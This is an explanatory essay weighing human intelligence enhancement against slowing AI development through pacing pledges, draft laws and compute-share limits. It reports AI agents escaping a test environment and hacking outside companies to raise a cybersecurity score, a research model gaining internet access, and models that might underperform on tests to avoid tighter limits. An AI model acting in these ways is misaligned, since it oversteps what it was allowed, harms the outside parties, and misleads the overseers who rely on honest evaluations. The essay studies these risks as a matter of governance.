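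Computing power may be the easier part, depending on how much detail the simulation needs. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the firing of every neuron in a human brain would take about 10^18 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputers can already do this. If the simulation had to include the electrical behaviour of each part of every neuron, they estimated 10^22, more than 5,000 times what the fastest machines of 2025 can do.

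The largest complete map of an adult animal's brain grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that pace, the first complete map of a human brain would arrive around 2106. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two data points, and AI could greatly speed up the work. But emulation would then depend on powerful AI and arrive after it, too late to help people control that AI.

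In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that scientists trying to copy a brain might learn enough about how brains work to build a new kind of AI before they could emulate a person. Research meant to help humans keep pace with AI could then cause them to fall behind sooner.

### How the timescales compare

The dates for embryos in the table below include the twenty or so years it takes to grow up.

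| Method | Results so far | Possible gain | When it could affect important decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Equivalent to 2–3 IQ points | Little more from existing drugs | Now |
| Schooling and training | 1–5 IQ points per year of school, 6–11% smaller forecast errors | Modest | Now, or within a few years |
| Embryo selection | No selected child has grown up | About 3–7 IQ points | From the late 2040s |
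| Iterated embryo selection | None in humans | Perhaps tens of IQ points | Around 2060 |
| Editing many genes | None in humans | Perhaps tens of IQ points | Around 2075 |
| Brain–computer interfaces | 8 bits per second, about as fast as a mouse | Unknown for judgement | Unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | Simple model of a fly's brain | Very large | Around 2100 on the past trend |
| AI, for comparison | Length of tasks doubles about every four months | Very large | Now, with some forecasters expecting AI to replace a company's researchers in 2027 |

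Even if AI's capability doubled only every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold before a chosen embryo became an adult.

Enhancement has better prospects against threats that develop over many decades, such as climate change, where a generation of slightly more capable scientists could be useful. Most of the enhancement methods that might be ready for the next few years of AI development are small improvements on things people already do.

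### Whether slowing AI would buy enough time

Advocates of enhancement can answer that people could slow AI down to give enhancement time to work, and that more capable people could then build advanced AI safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and see making humans smarter as one promising use of the extra time.

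The idea is older than the present boom in AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) argued that, apart from brain emulation, iterated embryo selection might be the only way to amplify intelligence enough to improve humanity's chances substantially.

The necessary delay would be long. If dangerous AI is N years away at the present pace and useful enhancement is M years away, enhancement arrives first only if AI progresses at less than N/M of its present speed. If N is 3 and M is 20, as for ordinary embryo selection, the limit is 15%. If M is 35, as for iterated selection, it is about 9%. Halving the pace of AI would delay dangerous AI by only three years.

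Keeping AI that slow for decades would itself require an extraordinary ability to steer technology, which enhancement was supposed to provide. Advocates of enhancement can reply that restricting AI for 30 years is easier than restricting it forever, and that a temporary halt needs a plan for ending it. This reply is reasonable, since governments might accept a long delay more readily if they knew its purpose. But it means that enhancement would supplement a slowdown in AI rather than replace it.

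Advocates can also point out that even a small enhancement programme could be worth running, because a few thousand exceptionally able researchers might be enough to solve the hardest problems in AI safety. However, some of the programme's children might choose to build AI instead of working on its safety.

MIRI was unsure whether iterated selection would help. Smarter people might be wiser and more likely to make AI safe. But MIRI thought the work of building powerful AI was easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so additional brilliant researchers might speed up AI development more than safety research. In that case, enhancement would help only if the restrictions on AI stayed in place after the enhanced researchers had grown up.

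## Slowing, limiting and redirecting technology

If people can't make themselves much more capable in time, they can try to change the technology instead. They could speed up defences, slow down the most dangerous work or limit how much of it anyone does. Any such plan has to act on something people can control, such as money, chips or laboratories. Somebody also has to enforce it and be able to detect cheating.

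### Building defences first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. The approach aims only to change the order in which technologies arrive, so it does not require stopping any of them forever.

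If a tool for designing deadly germs were eight years away and a vaccine system fast enough to stop them were twelve years away, people would be exposed for four years. Speeding up the vaccine system by two years and delaying the tool by two years would close the gap, although both technologies would still arrive. Speeding up the defence by a year narrows the gap as much as delaying the danger by a year, and it is usually easier because a government can fund vaccine research without anyone else's agreement.

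*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes three ways a technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, as the weakened bacteria did after Asilomar. It can protect people without changing the risky technology, as a vaccine does. Or it can replace the risky technology, as other chemicals replaced CFCs.

Governments and charities can speed up the development of defences with grants, prizes and promises to buy. In 2020, governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, so that companies could build up production early. Delaying dangerous technology is harder. A funder can refuse to pay for experiments that make viruses spread more easily, but a private company or an army may pay instead. Breaches of a ban are also hard to detect, because a laboratory developing a vaccine may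 also need to grow the germ.

In AI, too, research meant to be protective can speed up the development of powerful systems. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which drew far more money into building powerful AI. Researchers' good intentions are therefore a poor guide to whether their work is protective.

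Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version of the idea "defensive acceleration". *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) reports that he opposed slowing or pausing AI and wanted faster progress on four kinds of defence. Two are physical, one against large threats and one against germs, and the other two protect computers and information. He fears powerful governments as well as powerful machines, and many of these defences need no central authority. Clean air in a building, for instance, makes the people inside safer from airborne germs whether or not anyone is monitoring the world's laboratories.

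In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin went further and suggested that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to favour one country or company.

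Defences alone aren't enough if a dangerous technology improves faster than they do, or if no defence exists. Many people inside the AI industry have concluded that they also need to slow the technology down.

### What AI companies have done and promised

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

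That month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to begin pacing. Because they know the industry from inside, their statement is good evidence that nobody could yet control the speed of AI development as a whole.

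Individual companies could still stop their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that such training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These pauses gave the company time to fix its own systems but were too short to give governments or other companies much time, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended.

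Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6–12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
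2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

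On 29 September, Amodei, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits the speed of AI development. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls it only "a start".

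In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

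In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per AI generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping control, the waits would delay this by at most 84 days.

We can also measure a waiting period by how much it reduces the length of tasks that the models used for research can complete. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a 14-day wait reduces it by a factor of about 1.08, a 90-day wait by about 1.7, and a nine-month wait by 4.8. If the doubling time fell to one month, the 14-day wait would reduce it by a factor of 1.4 and the nine-month wait by about 500. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is probably when people need it most. But outsiders would learn that staff had used a new model too early only if an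 embedded evaluator or an employee told them.

Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do too, and a private agreement among them might be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that uncertainty about this law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the clearest example. A government could solve the problem by permitting such agreements or imposing the same limit on every company.

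### Laws that governments have drafted

California has gone furthest towards imposing limits. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" in September, two years after vetoing a bill that contained one. In November the resulting report recommended independent testing throughout training and use, and emergency power to shut down dangerous models. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

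On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit how much of their computing power five leading companies could devote to AI self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill would require minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models in research. He supports the bill, although a year earlier he would have been too worried about officials applying such a law badly to do so.

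Congress has only proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 23-fold in that time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

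| Measure | What it acts on | Who enforces it | How cheating would come to light | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Its own training runs | OpenAI | Staff or leaks | Done, and over |
| Anthropic's training delay | Its next model | Anthropic | Evaluators or staff | Under way |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Safety practices | Evaluators can report but not punish | Their reports | Begun |
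| 14-day wait | Use of new models in research | Anthropic | Evaluators or staff | Promised |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Their own boards | Outside auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| California's November report | Testing, shutdown and self-improvement | The state | Independent testing and incident reports | Recommended |
| SB 27 | Share of computing power used for self-improvement | The state's emergency office | Verified monthly reports | Introduced |
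| SAFE AI Act | Growth of capabilities | A federal regulator | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

So far, companies have promised to slow development more than they have slowed it. The pauses and the delay lasted weeks, or a couple of months at most. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as before.

### How a limit on research computing would work

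SB 27 resembles a plan that the AI Futures Project published in the summer. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that compute is an attractive target for regulation because governments can monitor it and limit access to it. Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because officials can count them.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for everything that makes models more capable, including training.

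Companies could keep earning money, so the limit should be easier for them to accept than a full pause. They would also have little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety research, because they would pay for it and their competitors would read the results. Some safety research would still make models more capable. The AI Futures Project's model of the plan assumes that this benefit equals another 5% of compute, so capabilities research effectively gets 10%.

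The limit slows a company more as it automates its research. Suppose a company used to spend half its chips on capabilities research, so the limit cuts its effective research compute to a fifth of the earlier level, and that output follows the square-root rule, in which labour and compute matter equally. If people do the research, only the compute for experiments falls, and software improves at √(1/5), or about 45%, of its earlier pace. If AI does the research, labour falls by the same proportion because the AI researchers run on the same chips, and the pace falls to 20%.

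Auditors would need access like an employee's to check what the chips were doing. If the company secretly used 5% of its customer chips for research, it would add 35,000 chips to the 50,000 working openly on capabilities. An auditor could measure customer use to within 5% and still miss this 70% increase in the activity the law was meant to limit. The AI Futures Project recommends harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers, and it expects technical checks, such as monitoring data-centre networks, to help later.

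A company could also obey the percentages while still defeating their purpose. It might pay another firm to generate training data, or train on what its models did for customers, so the plan forbids both. Two rivals might rent each other's models for research and count all of it as outside use. Companies might also make their models perform badly on tests so that the government sees no need to tighten the limit, although further training can often reveal hidden abilities.

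A fixed percentage limit also restricts research less as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock doubled every year, 10% of it would equal the original research allocation after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5). Better software would shorten that time. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage, as California's quarterly adjustments would allow, or limit the number of chips directly.

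The other chips would still exist, and if the law lapsed, a company could move them from serving customers to research overnight, increasing its research effort up to tenfold. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which might last long enough for a large stock of chips to build up.

The AI Futures Project sees another weakness in a constant percentage. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak, but a delay is most valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety research. Ideally, the project would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and hold the companies below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. With three companies, that would add up to a 40% chance in about 17 months (1 − 0.99^51), which is horrifying, but in the same illustration the risk at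 full speed is 75%. Nobody has a reliable way to measure such risks, so for now a limit on compute is much easier to enforce.

### Rivals, incumbents and lost benefits

The most common objection to slowing AI is that rivals won't slow down. In the race model, a team that takes precautions alone may lose. In the United States, this worry is mainly about China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, the United States could slow down for a limited time and speed up again if China came close. It might keep more of its lead by pausing to improve security, since a foreign government could otherwise steal each new model.

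This reply doesn't work for a slowdown of decades, which would need an agreement with China. Inspectors would then have to catch a government hiding data centres, which is harder than catching a company. The two countries have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

A single company has even less room to slow down than a country. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies, in effect, that if careful companies stopped, less careful companies or authoritarian states would build the technology instead. Häggström is right that competition doesn't excuse causing a catastrophe. But whether one company could prevent a catastrophe by stopping depends on how others respond, and no leading company has stopped for long enough to find out.

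Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheap copies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it. A self-interested warning can still be true, but the self-interest is a good reason to have someone other than the companies set the limits and check that they are followed.

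Rules that apply only to the leading companies would burden small ones less. SB 27 would cover only five companies, and Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. But setting the same percentage for every company still favours large ones, because a company with ten times as many chips as a rival keeps ten times as many for research. Rules about releasing models could also be hardest for developers who let anyone download their models, since they can't take a dangerous model back.

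Delaying AI could also delay cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have saved a tenth of them, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 82 million of the people now alive, on average. The deaths and the lives saved would balance at a reduction of about 0.07 percentage points, so the delay wouldn't have to reduce the risk by much to be worthwhile. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, it would lead to millions of deaths without preventing extinction.

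People can reduce this downside by slowing only the research that makes AI more powerful. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends policies that barely slow the spread of existing AI and don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Under the compute-share limit, hospitals and drug companies might even get more use of existing models, because more chips would serve customers.

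### Whether slowing down lowers the total risk

Slowing technology could make a catastrophe more likely if it prolongs a dangerous period. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell find that faster development of technology as a whole can raise the yearly risk for a while but usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

Faster progress may reduce existential risk partly because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Suppose someone's wellbeing is 1 − 1/c, where c is their consumption, and c = 1 is just enough to make life worth living. At a consumption of 2, losing a tenth of it lowers their wellbeing by 11%, so they would accept that loss only to avoid at least an 11% chance of death. At a consumption of 20,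 losing a tenth lowers their wellbeing by only 0.6%, so they would accept it to avoid a chance of death as small as 0.6%. A society that reasons this way may face rising risk while it is poor and falling risk once it is rich, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for two main exceptions. Faster growth may not help if governments fail badly enough to buy the safety people want, or if speed is itself dangerous. A simplified calculation shows how much the second exception matters. Let v be the speed of progress, with 1 as the present speed, and suppose the yearly risk is proportional to v^z. The time spent in the dangerous period is proportional to 1/v. The total risk, added up over the period, is then

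H × v^(z−1)

where H is the total at the present speed. If H is 0.2, the chance of catastrophe at the present speed is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Halving the speed raises it to 33% if the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology (z = 0). It makes no difference if each new step carries a fixed risk (z = 1). If the yearly risk grows with the square of the speed (z = 2), halving the speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%.

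Nobody has measured z for AI. It may well be high, since faster progress leaves people less time to correct mistakes. Competition is also a reason to expect policy to fail. Both exceptions therefore seem likely to apply to AI, though neither is certain to be strong enough.

Pacing AI also differs from slowing technology as a whole, because vaccine research and economic growth would continue. The main safety drawback is that people would face other dangers for longer without help from better AI. If those dangers carry a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe each year, a year's delay adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. On safety grounds alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, a good system of regulation lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. If a year's delay achieved even a hundredth of that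 reduction, or 0.35 percentage points, it would be worthwhile.

This argument supports a temporary delay with a plan for using the time, not permanent stagnation.

### Control that nobody can undo

Somebody could abuse the power to slow technology everywhere. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes the extreme case, a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers check for signs that the wearer is building a forbidden weapon, and officers step in if there are any. He describes it to show what it might take to stop every small group if some easily made weapon could destroy a city, and he doesn't recommend building it now.

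Surveillance would not stop governments from racing each other, so Bostrom also considers a much stronger world government. But he admits that both remedies carry serious risks. A tyrant with total surveillance could crush every revolt before it began, and a world government would have no outside rivals to resist it or show people a better way to live. He warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

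Such a system could cause lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot undo. Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so a world authority could cause one existential catastrophe while preventing another. This risk also grows the longer the authority exists. If a tyrant had a 0.5% chance each year of taking permanent control of it, the chance would be about 5% over 10 years and 63% over 200 (1 − 0.995^200). A government facing a 20% risk of extinction might reasonably accept a 5% risk of permanent tyranny to avoid it, but not a 63% risk.

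That is a strong argument for temporary powers, but people often fail to give them up. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports Buterin's similar warning that large political campaigns for AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash.

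Controlling AI requires much less surveillance than Bostrom's panopticon as long as the most powerful systems need huge data centres, because inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings instead of eight billion people. This advantage would disappear if better software let someone build a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers. Governments would then have to choose between intrusive surveillance and relying on defences. Pacing could delay that choice, and differential development could make it easier by developing defences in advance.

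The design of a limit also affects how easily someone can abuse it. A rule that lets officials decide whose models are too risky gives them a lot of room to punish a company they dislike, as the AI Futures Project concedes about its own preferred system. They would have little room to do so under a fixed rule, such as one requiring every company to use 70% of its compute to serve customers. Using an emergency power to shut down a model requires some judgement, but a court could review each use soon afterwards.

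Another useful feature of Buterin's chips is that they stop working unless several bodies keep renewing their permission. To prevent lock-in, a limit on technology should instead expire unless several independent governments renew it. No single government could then keep the limit in place for its own benefit. But any one of them could also end it, perhaps when AI was most dangerous, so the arrangement would protect better against tyranny but less well against the technology.
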